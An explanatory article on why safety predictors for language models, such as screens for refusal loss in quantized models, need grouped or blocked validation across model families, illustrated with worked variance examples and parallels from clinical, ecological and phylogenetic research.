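# Testing whether safety predictors work on unseen model families: grouped and blocked validation

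## Safety predictors and the problem of related models

A safety predictor is a rule or fitted statistical model that estimates a safety outcome of an AI model from measurements that take less work than a full safety test. The outcome might be the share of harmful requests that a language model refuses, or how often jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around those refusals) succeed. The measurements can be as simple as the wording of the refusals or as technical as the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt. People want to use these predictors on models that nobody has tested yet. Validation studies check whether the predictors will work on such models, but a recurring weakness of these studies is that many of the models in them are related to one another.

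Full safety tests are expensive, which makes predicting their results attractive. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, put 2,622 attack prompts to each model, or more than 200,000 responses for the 79 models with complete answers. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that a full pass over modern safety benchmarks can take hundreds of thousands of responses. In principle, the test must be repeated whenever the weights or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) change, because either can alter the result. For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models through nine benchmarks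 once at about $40,000. Most of those benchmarks measure capability, but safety tests of agents face similar costs.

There are also too many models for anyone to run a full safety battery on each. Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, held 1.86 million of all kinds when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped it in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

Passing an unsafe version of a model is worse than flagging a safe one, because the unsafe version may go to users untested, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary full test. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found a compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, whose refusal rate dropped by 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality rose by 8. A team that looked only at quality would plausibly have released it.

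### Two kinds of predictor

A model-level predictor treats each model, or each version of a model, as one data point. Each is a row in a table, with quick measurements in some columns and the result of the full safety test in another. Kadadekar's table has 51 rows, made from six base models at several levels of compression, and Kadadekar uses changes in refusal wording to screen for rows that need direct testing. Helm and colleagues work with models from many providers. They place models on a map according to how similar their answers are, and predict a new model's susceptibility to jailbreaks from the models around it. A version of their method that uses ten prompts instead of 2,622, along with the attack results on those ten, separated the most susceptible quarter of models from the rest far better than guessing.

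A prompt-level predictor judges single prompts or outputs, and researchers then apply it to another model. It is usually a linear probe. The researcher picks a layer of the network, records its activations (the numbers the layer computes) for a few hundred labelled prompts, and fits a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models with 450 prompts and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each base. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes among six models that differ in architecture and size, using 600 ordinary sentences to align one model's activations with another's.

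Alpman and Altun say that when the original labelled texts are still available, training a new probe on the new model takes few resources and is usually better than reusing the old one. Transferring the old probe helps when the texts have been deleted, when privacy rules prevent moving them, or when they belong to an outside vendor.

For a model-level predictor, the sample size is the number of rows. For a probe, the sample size for a claim that it will work on the next model is the number of models tested, although the number of prompts can look like the sample size. Tsatsos has 2,474 prompts in an independent test set, but the sample for that claim is four base models and eight successors, however many prompts each is given.

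### How models come to be related

Most open language models begin as a copy of an existing model, which a developer then alters. In fine-tuning, the developer continues to train the copy on new data, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's behavior without copying its weights. Developers also merge models by combining the weights of two or more.

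Quantization reduces the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. Weights are typically 16-bit numbers, so a model with 7 billion of them takes up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. GPTQ and AWQ are two common quantization methods, or schemes, that usually store weights in 4 bits, while the GGUF formats offer a range from about 8 bits down to 2.

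A safety predictor for quantized models would be useful because quantization changes a model's behavior in ways that are hard to guess from the scheme's name. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization tends to degrade safety but can also make a model refuse more often. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), refusal and the ability to follow instructions degraded independently, so testing one was a poor way to judge the other.

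Lineage is the record of which models came from which, described in the terms of a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the root as a pretrained model with no fine-tuning and gives every other model exactly one parent. Models with the same parent are siblings. Laufer and colleagues trace a typical case, IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model had 18 children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants, and the tree held 147 models over five generations at the time of the snapshot.

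Model lineages often don't form a simple tree. A merged model has several parents. A distilled model takes its weights from one model and its behavior from another. The distilled successors in Tsatsos's study, for example, start from Qwen and Llama weights, but all of them learned from text generated by the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Lineages can also be hard to trace because, as Ritch (2026) notes in *Spanner*, the documentation of new models is frequently incomplete.

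A model family is a more loosely defined set of models that share a developer line, an architecture or starting weights, such as Llama or Qwen. Authors define families differently, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses. Kadadekar's six base models fall into four families by developer line (Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen). Helm and colleagues treat each provider as a family. Tsatsos counts each base model and its successors as one family, which gives four families, but three of the four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 line. Counting by developer line gives only two families, which weakens the claim that a result held in all four.

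The difficulty arises because related models resemble each other. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its license, languages and intended task, and found more overlap within families than between random pairs. Sibling models were on average more alike than parent and child. The similarity extends beyond descriptive data, since related models also tend to make the same errors.

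### Training, testing and scoring

The standard way to check a predictor is to fit it on a training set and measure its performance on a separate test set. With little data, a single split wastes rows and the result depends heavily on which rows land in the test set, so researchers repeat the split. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k parts, or folds, and use each fold once as the test set. With ten rows and five folds, they fit the predictor five times on eight rows and test it each time on the other two. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each row its own fold, so ten rows require ten fits, each on nine rows and tested on the tenth. Kadadekar set aside the six uncompressed or least compressed baselines and used leave-one-out on the remaining 45 rows, refitting the screen's weights on 44 rows before scoring the one left out.

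Suppose a predictor gives risk scores to five model versions. The two that turn out to be unsafe scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three safe ones scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe row scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The two unsafe rows and three safe rows here make six pairs. The unsafe row at 0.9 scores higher than all three safe rows, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the scores put rows in order, and it needs no cutoff.

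Recall is the share of unsafe rows that the predictor catches, and it depends on the cutoff. If the user flags everything above 0.5, the predictor catches one of the two unsafe rows, so recall is 50%. A cutoff of 0.35 catches both. The safe row at 0.7 is a false alarm at either cutoff. For a screen that decides which versions may skip a safety test, recall is the number to look at first, because every unsafe row below the cutoff is wrongly approved.

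Calibration means that a score has the same meaning from one group of models to the next. If a predictor assigns a risk of 20% to each of ten versions, about two of them should prove unsafe; if six do, the predictor is badly calibrated for that group. A predictor can rank models well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a new family had the same pattern of safe and unsafe versions as the five above, but every score was half as large. The order would be unchanged and the AUC would still be 0.83, but the highest score would be 0.45, so the cutoff of 0.5 would flag nothing and recall would fall to zero.

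Tsatsos found a similar effect with real probes, testing them on OR-Bench, a public collection of toxic prompts and benign ones that merely sound alarming. When a probe moved from a base model to its distilled successor, its AUC on these prompts changed little, by between −0.015 and +0.042. With the cutoff unchanged, however, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the successors. Performance fell further when the prompts changed. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training collection caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

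### What goes wrong when the rows are relatives

All of these scores measure performance on the test set. They are evidence about performance on future models only if the test rows are related to the training rows in the same way that future models will be.

Kadadekar's matrix has about fifty rows, which come from six base models in four families. Each base model contributes six to eight of the 45 scored rows, so when leave-one-out validation sets one row aside, five to seven versions of the same base model stay in the training data. If the held-out row is Mistral 7B at one level of compression, for example, the predictor has already been trained on Mistral 7B at several others. A random split hardly helps. If a researcher draws nine of the 45 rows at random as a test set, the chance that it includes all six rows of a six-row base model is about one in 97,000.

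A predictor can do well on such a test by learning what is typical of each base model, including quirks that no other family shares. The result is a fair estimate of how the predictor will do on another compressed version of a model already in the table, but a poor one for the first model from a new developer, because the table contains no related models. Kadadekar acknowledges the exercise's limits and advises recalibrating the screen before using it elsewhere.

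Larger collections of models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Helm and colleagues repeatedly divided 79 models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, without regard to provider. One of their baselines predicts a model's susceptibility from the average for the same provider's training models, which is possible only because many test models have such relatives. Spagliardi and colleagues also split their models at random. With probes, the research question can itself involve related models, as when a study tests whether a probe trained on a base model works on its direct successor. The successor is a new model, but it is also the closest relative on which the probe could be tested.

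Other fields faced this problem long before AI safety did. In comparative biology, the data points are species, and closely related species share traits inherited from a common ancestor, so twenty species of finch don't provide twenty independent pieces of evidence about beaks and diet. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) compares a statistical model that treats languages as independent with one that gives each language family its own component, and the second fits the data far better.

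Medical researchers face the same problem when they build prediction models with data from several hospitals. Patients at one hospital share doctors, equipment and record-keeping practices, and a model may learn those practices along with the signs of disease. The natural check is to leave one hospital out of the training data and test the model on its patients.

In spatial ecology, data points are related by distance. Neighboring forest plots have much the same soil, weather and species, so a random split puts near-copies of the test plots into the training set. Ecologists responded by holding out whole blocks of the map. *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* (2017), a post from the ecology journal Ecography about a review and a set of simulations, recommends blocking wherever such dependence exists, even when the fitted model's errors show no sign of it. The post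 also warns that holding out a block can remove part of the range of conditions from the training data. The predictor then has to extrapolate, which may be harder than the task it will face in use.

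## How related models inflate a validation score

The amount that related models in the training data inflate a validation score depends mostly on what share of the variation in safety is between families. A small statistical model is enough to calculate this effect.

### A worked example

Suppose that the safety outcome of each row, such as a rescaled refusal rate, is the sum of three parts:

outcome = overall mean + family effect + row effect

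All rows in a family share its family effect, which might come from how the developer trained the original model to refuse. The row effect is specific to one version, such as the damage from one compression method. Both effects average zero and vary independently, so their variances add up to the total variance. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the family variance divided by the total variance, and it equals the correlation between two rows of the same family. It ranges from 0, where knowing a row's family doesn't help predict its safety, to 1, where all versions within a family are equally safe.

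Suppose a dataset has six families of ten rows each, with a family variance of 0.6 and a row variance of 0.4, so the total variance is 1 and ρ is 0.6. The predictor only identifies which family a row belongs to and predicts the average of that family's training rows. For a family with no training rows, it predicts the average of all training rows. It has learned no link between its measurements and safety.

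When leave-one-row-out validation sets a row aside, nine other rows from the same family stay in the training data. The prediction is their average, which contains the same family effect as the test row, so the family effect cancels when we subtract the prediction from the outcome. The remaining error comes from the test row's own effect, with variance 0.4, and the average of the other nine rows' effects, with variance 0.4/9. The mean squared error is about 0.44.

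Leave-one-family-out removes all ten relatives. The test row's family effect no longer cancels, which adds 0.6 to the error. The prediction is now the average of the other five families, which adds 0.6/5 from their family effects and 0.4/50 from their 50 row effects. With the test row's own row effect of 0.4, the total is about 1.13.

| Split | Test row's own effect | Its family effect | Error in the learned average | Mean squared error | R² |
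|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-row-out | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4/9 = 0.044 | 0.444 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-family-out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6/5 + 0.4/50 = 0.128 | 1.128 | −0.13 |

R² is the share of the variation that the predictor explains, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the error to the total variance. Predicting the true overall mean every time would give an R² of zero. The same predictor therefore explains more than half of the variation in one test and does worse than predicting the mean in the other.

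Leave-one-family-out slightly overestimates the error here, because each round trains on five families, while the finished predictor would train on all six. The finished predictor's error on a seventh family would be 1 + 0.6/6 + 0.4/60, or about 1.11. The leave-one-family-out estimate is 0.02 too high, and the leave-one-row-out estimate is 0.66 too low.

### How many independent rows there are

Related rows also make a data set look larger than it is. If the 60 rows were independent, the variance of their average would be 1/60, or 0.0167. With six families it is 0.6/6 + 0.4/60, or 0.1067, which is 6.4 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio the design effect. For groups of equal size m it is

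design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, 60/6.4, or about 9. The 60 related rows give an estimate of the average outcome about as precise as nine unrelated models would.

Adding more versions of the same families hardly increases the effective sample size. Six families with 100 rows each are equivalent to 9.9 independent rows, and adding more rows can't raise that above 10. Twelve families with five rows each are equivalent to about 18 independent rows, with only 60 rows in total.

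A low intraclass correlation can still matter when groups are large. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to biological research prompts, attributes only 2.2% of the variation in refusals to which prompt was used. With 100 responses per prompt, the design effect is still about 3.2. Correlation also affects how many prompts a safety test needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that 299 clean responses are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, provided the trials are approximately independent. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough under that assumption. If its prompts came in groups of ten close variants with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, they would count as roughly 274 independent prompts, which is too few.

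Language models do show family effects of this kind, at least in their accuracy. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 on average for two models from the same family, and at 0.53 for two from different families. Using all the correlations together, it estimated the effective number of independent models at 2.86. Because the correlation across families is also high, holding out a whole family removes only the extra similarity within it.

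The strength of the correlation also depends on which outcome is measured. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five fine-tuned versions of one Qwen2.5 model. The versions correlated at about 0.90 when all test questions were pooled. On the composite score that the leaderboard would use to rank them, the correlation was 0.46, because a mathematics test with 9% of the questions produced 91% of that score's variance. The composite correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single questions. An intraclass correlation measured for refusal rates is therefore a poor estimate of the one for jailbreak success.

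With six families, the estimate is also imprecise. If the data in the worked example gave an estimate of 0.6, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.91.

### Four routes to an inflated score

The predictor in the worked example had access to each row's family. Deleting the family name from the table doesn't remove that information, because other columns can identify the family just as well. The number of layers or a model's stock refusal phrase may be enough. The clustering in *Hidden Clones* recovered much of the family structure from the models' errors alone.

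Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people and one measurement, walking speed, to show how a predictor can score well by recognizing individuals rather than diagnosing the disease. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and a test on people absent from the training data gives an accuracy of about 50%. But if each person contributes ten records and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set, the predictor can learn that anyone walking at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and its accuracy is then 100%.

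A signal can also be informative within each family and still fail on a new one, because its relation to safety differs between families. Suppose three versions in family A have signal values of 1, 2 and 3 and harmful-response rates of 30%, 20% and 10%. Three versions in family B have signal values of 6, 7 and 8 and rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. Within each family, a higher signal goes with less harm, but across all six versions the correlation is positive, at about 0.69, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A flexible predictor can learn a separate line for each family, and with enough rows it would score very well on a random split. But for a version from family C with a signal of 4, A's line predicts a rate of 0% and B's predicts 80%, and the training data doesn't show which line to use. If a higher signal goes with more harm in family C, the predictor will rank that family's versions less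 accurately than random guessing would.

Linguists have found such a reversal in real data. Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. *Computational Typology* puts the correlation at 0.39 across 1,182 languages when it treats them as independent. When the model separates the two levels, the correlation is 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. A rule learned from the pooled data would be useless for comparing two languages in one family. Relations can also vary from family to family. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) reports that an earlier study by Dunn and colleagues tested pairs of eight word-order features in four large language families and found virtually no agreement between families on which pairs were correlated. Kadadekar's quantization data also contain sign reversals.

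Tuning and feature selection can inflate a score even when the final test holds out whole families. Suppose a researcher screens 40 signals that have nothing to do with safety, each of which takes one value per family, and keeps the one that correlates best with the family averages. With six families, the chosen signal's correlation has an even chance of exceeding 0.89 in absolute value. With 60 unrelated models instead, it has an even chance of exceeding only 0.31. Running leave-one-family-out afterwards doesn't remove this inflation if it only refits the predictor's weights, because the researcher has already used every family to choose the signal.

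Saeb and colleagues warn of the same mistake in clinical work, where researchers often choose a model's settings to minimize error over the whole data set. Nested validation prevents this by repeating the tuning inside each training set, but the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* found that only 7% of studies used nested validation.

Selection on one model can also affect its relatives' scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, was built from items that a panel of models from five families got wrong. The paper then rescored each family on items chosen without regard to its own panel member. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Scores for Meta and DeepSeek still rose when the family average excluded the panel member. Selection lowered the relatives'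 scores in this case because the items were chosen for failures. A researcher who selects signals for success would instead raise a safety predictor's score.

Rows can also be related by compression method, because a typical table of quantized models includes the same methods in every family. Suppose each family in the worked example has one row for each of the same ten methods, and half of the row variance comes from the method. The variances are then 0.6 for family, 0.2 for method and 0.2 for the individual row. A predictor that learns the average effect of each method has an error of 0.96 and an R² of 0.04 under leave-one-family-out validation. On a new family compressed with a new method, its error is about 1.15 and its R² is −0.15. Leave-one-family-out validation therefore overstates how well the predictor works on new methods, although its estimate is fair for known ones.

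A shared judge, meaning the model or rule that labels responses as safe or unsafe, can similarly inflate a validation score. If the judge counts every apology as a refusal and the predictor is based on the number of apologies, its predictions will match the judge's labels in every family, whether or not the models withheld anything harmful.

Researchers can measure the effects of several groupings at once by estimating a separate variance for each. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does this for political neutrality in 11 models, dividing the variation among model, prompting language, topic and their combinations. Language was the largest systematic factor, and a split by model alone would have left the same languages in both the training and test sets.

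### The dispute over clinical records

Researchers in medical machine learning argued over whether such a split is too lenient. In their data, the groups are people and the rows are records from phones or wearable sensors. A record-wise split assigns records at random, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a person's records together.

Saeb and colleagues compared record-wise and subject-wise splits on a public data set of 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and using stairs. Each of the 10,299 records held 561 measurements from a window of about two and a half seconds. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to identify the activity from each record. They varied the number of people and folds and repeated each setting 100 times with new draws. With record-wise splits, the error was about 2%, even with only two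 people. With subject-wise splits, it was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30.

The experiment showed a gap but not which figure was right, so the team also simulated patients and healthy people, with known amounts of variation between and within people. They then tested each classifier on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise error was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap was widest with few people and narrowed as the number grew to 32, because individuals became harder to recognize.

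Finally, they reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from such devices. Twenty-eight (45%) used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracy figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise studies and 13.0% for subject-wise ones. The papers covered different diseases and devices, so the split may not explain the whole difference. The simulation is better evidence because its true answer is known.

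One of the paper's reviewers, Max Little, disagreed. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, he argued that records can cluster by person without depending on one another, since each might be an independent draw from a mixture of people. A random split would then give training and test sets the same distribution, as the theory of cross-validation requires. Holding out a person would make the distributions differ and remove a necessary part of the pattern from the training data. The classifier would then underfit, which could explain the high subject-wise errors. For one feature in a Parkinson's dataset, Little found that each person's values had a different distribution from everyone else's, although successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated.

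The worked example above fits Little's description, because the rows within each family are independent once we fix the six families. Leave-one-row-out correctly estimates the error on further rows from those families, but its estimate is 0.66 too low for a seventh family. Little's argument therefore supports record-wise splits for predictions about people already in the data, but not about new patients. The underfitting he describes does occur, but it usually biases the estimate less than leaving out single rows does. With only two families of ten rows, leave-one-family-out would overstate the error on a new family by 0.32, while leave-one-row-out would understate it by 0.88.

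Other parts of Little's critique apply more strongly to safety predictors. Estimates from a few very different people vary widely, and so will estimates from a few model families. Holding out groups also fails to reveal a confound shared across them. In Little's example, all the healthy people in a data set are younger than the patients, so a classifier can succeed by detecting age. Similarly, if every unsafe family in a table consisted of small models, a predictor that had learned only model size would pass a leave-one-family-out test.

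Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed with Saeb and colleagues about diagnosis but added that the intended use should decide the split. A method for new patients should be tested on people with no records in the training data, while a method that forecasts a known patient's condition should be given that patient's past records and tested on later ones. In their reply, Saeb and colleagues conceded that subject-wise validation can also be too optimistic, because the developers have seen all the data and may adjust their method to it. They still held that record-wise splits would let a classifier "diagnose" Parkinson's from nose length.

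The argument did not settle which split researchers use. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three blood samples each, recommends running both, on the grounds that one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. Running both is useful, as Little also suggested, because a large gap between the scores points to a predictor that recognizes individuals. But true performance isn't halfway between the two scores, and in the worked example it is almost equal to the leave-one-family-out score. Random splits of pooled records also remain in use. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review, describes two studies in which different days of data from the same person could fall on both sides of the split.

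### Shared descent in biology and linguistics

People in a clinical study are mostly unrelated, so grouping the data by person captures most of the dependence. AI models have ancestors, as species do, so their relationships have more structure than a list of groups can capture. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, the biologist Felsenstein (1985) gives an example in which someone measures the brain and body sizes of eight species to see how the two traits correlate. The species provide eight independent data points if they all split from a common ancestor at once and then evolved separately, but barely more than four if they form four pairs of close relatives.

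In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species descend from two ancestors, 20 from each. Plotting two traits across all 40 species shows a statistically significant trend, but there is no trend within either group. The whole trend comes from the difference between the two group averages, which are just two points, and any two points lie on a line. Felsenstein calculates that the plot contains "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points. Drawing species at random from the pool doesn't help, because the sample still comes from two ancestors. Drawing models at random from a public repository has the same problem when a few base models have most of the descendants.

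Grouping by family accounts for part of this dependence. Statisticians often give each family its own intercept, a constant that absorbs the family effect in the worked example. *Computational Typology* notes that these intercepts miss differences in how closely languages are related. They treat Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and Greek because all three are Indo-European. They also assume that members of every family are equally alike, although the Mongolic languages diverged some 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic languages more than 10,000 years ago. Models that also use the family tree predict left-out languages better. In both of the chapter's case studies, family intercepts closed about 78% of the gap in predictive accuracy between a model that assumes languages are independent and one that uses the tree.

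Some models in a family are more closely related than others. Two compressed copies of one chat model are nearly identical, while two generations of Llama may differ in size, training data and safety training. If we treat both pairs as equally related, we misjudge how much evidence each pair adds.

Separate model families may also be related, because they may have learned from the same web text or the same teacher model. Linguists have a similar problem. In *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022) describe decades of attempts to assemble samples of unrelated languages. One sample of 50 took at most one language from each known family, yet three of its members may share a remote ancestor. They conclude that sampling can never achieve full independence.

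Felsenstein solved this by comparing differences between relatives instead of the raw values. The difference between two sibling species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between two siblings elsewhere on the tree. Eight species yield seven such contrasts. For compressed models, the analogous step is to predict the change from the uncompressed parent. This removes the safety level that parent and copy share, but not a family's particular way of responding to compression. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) note in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* that the method requires a detailed tree and a specific model of how traits change, and few collections of AI models come with either.

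### When the score is not inflated

If families don't differ in safety, a predictor gains nothing from recognizing them. When the family variance in the worked example is zero and the row variance is 1, the predictor's R² is −0.11 under leave-one-row-out and −0.02 under leave-one-family-out. The row-wise figure is now lower because an average of nine rows is noisier than an average of 50. Felsenstein allows for a similar exception in biology, when species adapt to their present surroundings so fast that their traits no longer reflect their ancestry, but he doubts that this happens often and asks researchers to state the assumption openly. Saeb and colleagues describe another exception, a predictor that can't represent the differences between individuals, though they report never having seen one in biomedical data.

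Researchers can check for a family effect before choosing a method. Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend shuffling the observed values among the tips of the tree many times to see whether relatives are more alike in the real data than in the shuffled data. The same test works with family labels in place of a tree. It should include the predictor's errors as well as the safety outcomes, since a signal can mean different things in families with the same average safety. A negative result from six families is weak evidence that there is no family effect, because a test with so few groups will miss moderate effects.

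A family effect is also harmless when the predictor will be used only on new versions of models already in the table. In the worked example, the expected error is then the leave-one-row-out figure of about 0.44. The predictor can legitimately use family information in that case, and a test that withheld it would make the predictor look worse than it is.

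## Choosing the split that matches the claim

Validating a safety predictor starts with deciding which future models it must handle. That decision determines which rows must be held out of the training set together, and the same table of models can give very different scores depending on the claim being tested.

A study of pipeline leaks shows how much the choice of split can change measured accuracy. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh et al., 2026) re-examined a classifier that detects leaks from pressure readings, for which an earlier paper had reported 100% accuracy. The data came from a six-meter test pipe carrying air and water at 15 combinations of gas and liquid speed, with three recordings at each combination: one with no leak, one with a single leak and one with two. When the classifier trained on the first 80% of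 the data from every combination and was tested on the rest, its accuracy was 93.3%. When it was tested on each combination in turn after training on the others, accuracy fell to 59.1% (guessing gives 33%) and the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 34%. The change of split caused about 31 of the 34 lost percentage points, and removing the flow speeds from the classifier's inputs caused the rest.

An operator whose pipe always runs at speeds already in the data needs something like the first figure, and an operator who changes the speeds needs the second. Even the first figure supports only a narrow claim, because the test data were the last few seconds of 30-second recordings that the classifier had already trained on.

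### A ladder of claims

Each claim about a safety predictor for compressed language models needs its own split. The easiest claim is that the predictor works on another version of a model already in the table. The hardest is that it works on a model whose developer and storage format are both absent from the table.

| The predictor must work on | Example | Rows to hold out together | What the training data may still contain |
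|---|---|---|---|
| A new compression of a known model | The AWQ version of a model whose GPTQ version is in the table | Single rows | Other versions of the same model, and the same scheme on other models |
| A new size in a known family | A 3-billion-weight model when the table has its 1-billion-weight sibling | All versions of one base model | Other sizes from the same generation |
| A new generation of a known family | Qwen3 when the table stops at Qwen2.5 | All models of that generation and any later one | Earlier generations |
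| A new family | The first model from a new developer | The whole family | Other families, compressed with the same schemes |
| A new quantization scheme | A known model in a format absent from the table | All rows with that scheme, in every family | The same models under other schemes |
| A new family with a new scheme | A new developer's model in a new format | One family's rows under one scheme, with all other rows of that family or scheme left out of training | Other families under other schemes |

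From the first claim to the fourth, the split removes more and more of the test model's relatives from the training data. A new scheme tests a different kind of generalization, which may be easier or harder than generalizing to a new family. The split by generation also has to train on older models and test on newer ones. If a researcher trains on Qwen3 and tests on Qwen2.5, the predictor learns from models that didn't exist when a user would have needed the prediction.

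The earlier example with shared compression methods shows how much the score can depend on the claim. It had six families, each with one row for each of ten methods, and variances of 0.6 for family, 0.2 for method and 0.2 for the individual row. Suppose the predictor learns the average effect of every family and method in its training data. For a missing combination of a known family and a known method, its error is the row's own 0.2 plus about 0.07 from imprecision in the learned averages, which gives an R² of 0.73. For a known family with a new method, the method's effect is also unknown, so the error rises to 0.44 and R² falls to 0.56. As calculated earlier, R² is 0.04 for a new family with a known method and −0.15 when both are new. Each family has only one base model, so the example gives no scores for new sizes or generations. Those scores would depend on how much of the family variance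 lies between sizes and between generations.

A good score on a new family is usually a cautious estimate for new versions of known models, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Splits that group rows by two attributes at once are easy to misread. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses measurements taken during fine-tuning to detect programming faults in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The benchmark has 5,556 labeled runs from seven models and nine tasks. The tool's F1, a score that balances missed faults against false alarms, was between 0.826 and 0.909.

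Splitting such data by model-task pair keeps all runs of one model on one task together, so near-identical runs don't appear in both the training and test sets. But when model A on task 1 is the test set, the training data still contain model A on other tasks and other models on task 1. The score therefore supports the claim that the tool works on a new pairing of a known model and a known task. It doesn't support a claim about an eighth model, which would require holding out all runs of one model at a time. The sample size for that claim is the number of models, seven, even though there could be as many as 63 pairs.

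A table of compressed models has the same structure, because each row is a pair of a base model and a quantization scheme. Grouping by pair is therefore leave-one-row-out validation, which tests the first claim on the ladder.

### The case for blocking

Ecologists have studied the choice of split closely because most of a species or forest map consists of predictions for places nobody has surveyed. In their 2017 review, *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues tested random and blocked splits on several kinds of data with related observations.

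Its first simulation used 100 artificial landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of a species depended on four environmental variables, and nearby cells had similar values. The team trained a random forest to predict abundance in each landscape. Because the landscapes were artificial, the team could measure each model's true error on new landscapes by applying it to the other 99. Random splits underestimated this error. Holding out whole blocks of the grid gave much closer estimates, as did buffered leave-one-out, which tests one cell at a time and removes all training cells within a chosen radius of it.

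The models' errors were correlated up to a distance of about ten cells. A buffer of that radius was enough, but blocks had to be substantially larger because a cell at the edge of a block still has close neighbors in the training data.

The next case used real data from 43 female elk tracked by satellite in Alberta. The models predicted which habitats the animals would use. Splitting the position records at random suggested outstanding performance. Holding out whole animals lowered the scores and made them vary much more between folds. A stricter split also kept animals with overlapping home ranges in the same fold, but performance fell no further, so Roberts and colleagues concluded that the records should be grouped by individual animal.

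Researchers can look for the right grouping of AI models in the same way, by holding out single versions first, then base models, then generations, then families. If the score stops falling at some level, relatedness above that level probably matters little for the predictor, but with only a few families, noise can hide a further fall.

The choice of split also affects which predictor a researcher selects. In another simulation, Roberts and colleagues created 50 imaginary species whose body mass depended on latitude, with random variation that followed an evolutionary tree. They then compared eight formulas of increasing complexity for the relation. Random cross-validation picked the correct formula in fewer than a fifth of the simulations, and more often picked one that was too complex. Holding out whole branches of the tree worked well. A regression that included the tree in its error term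 did best, picking the correct formula 60% of the time, but its own estimate of the prediction error was still too low, so a predictor that accounts for lineage still needs a blocked test.

Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend blocking even if the model already accounts for the structure of the data. They make an exception for models that will predict only for the places or individuals they were trained on, where a random split may be fair. Blocking can force a model to extrapolate, and they also show how to limit this. In the landscape simulation, the blocked estimates were closest to the truth when the team scored only test cells whose environment had a counterpart in the training data. They advise keeping blocks no larger than necessary, training on as much data as possible and spreading predictor values evenly across the folds.

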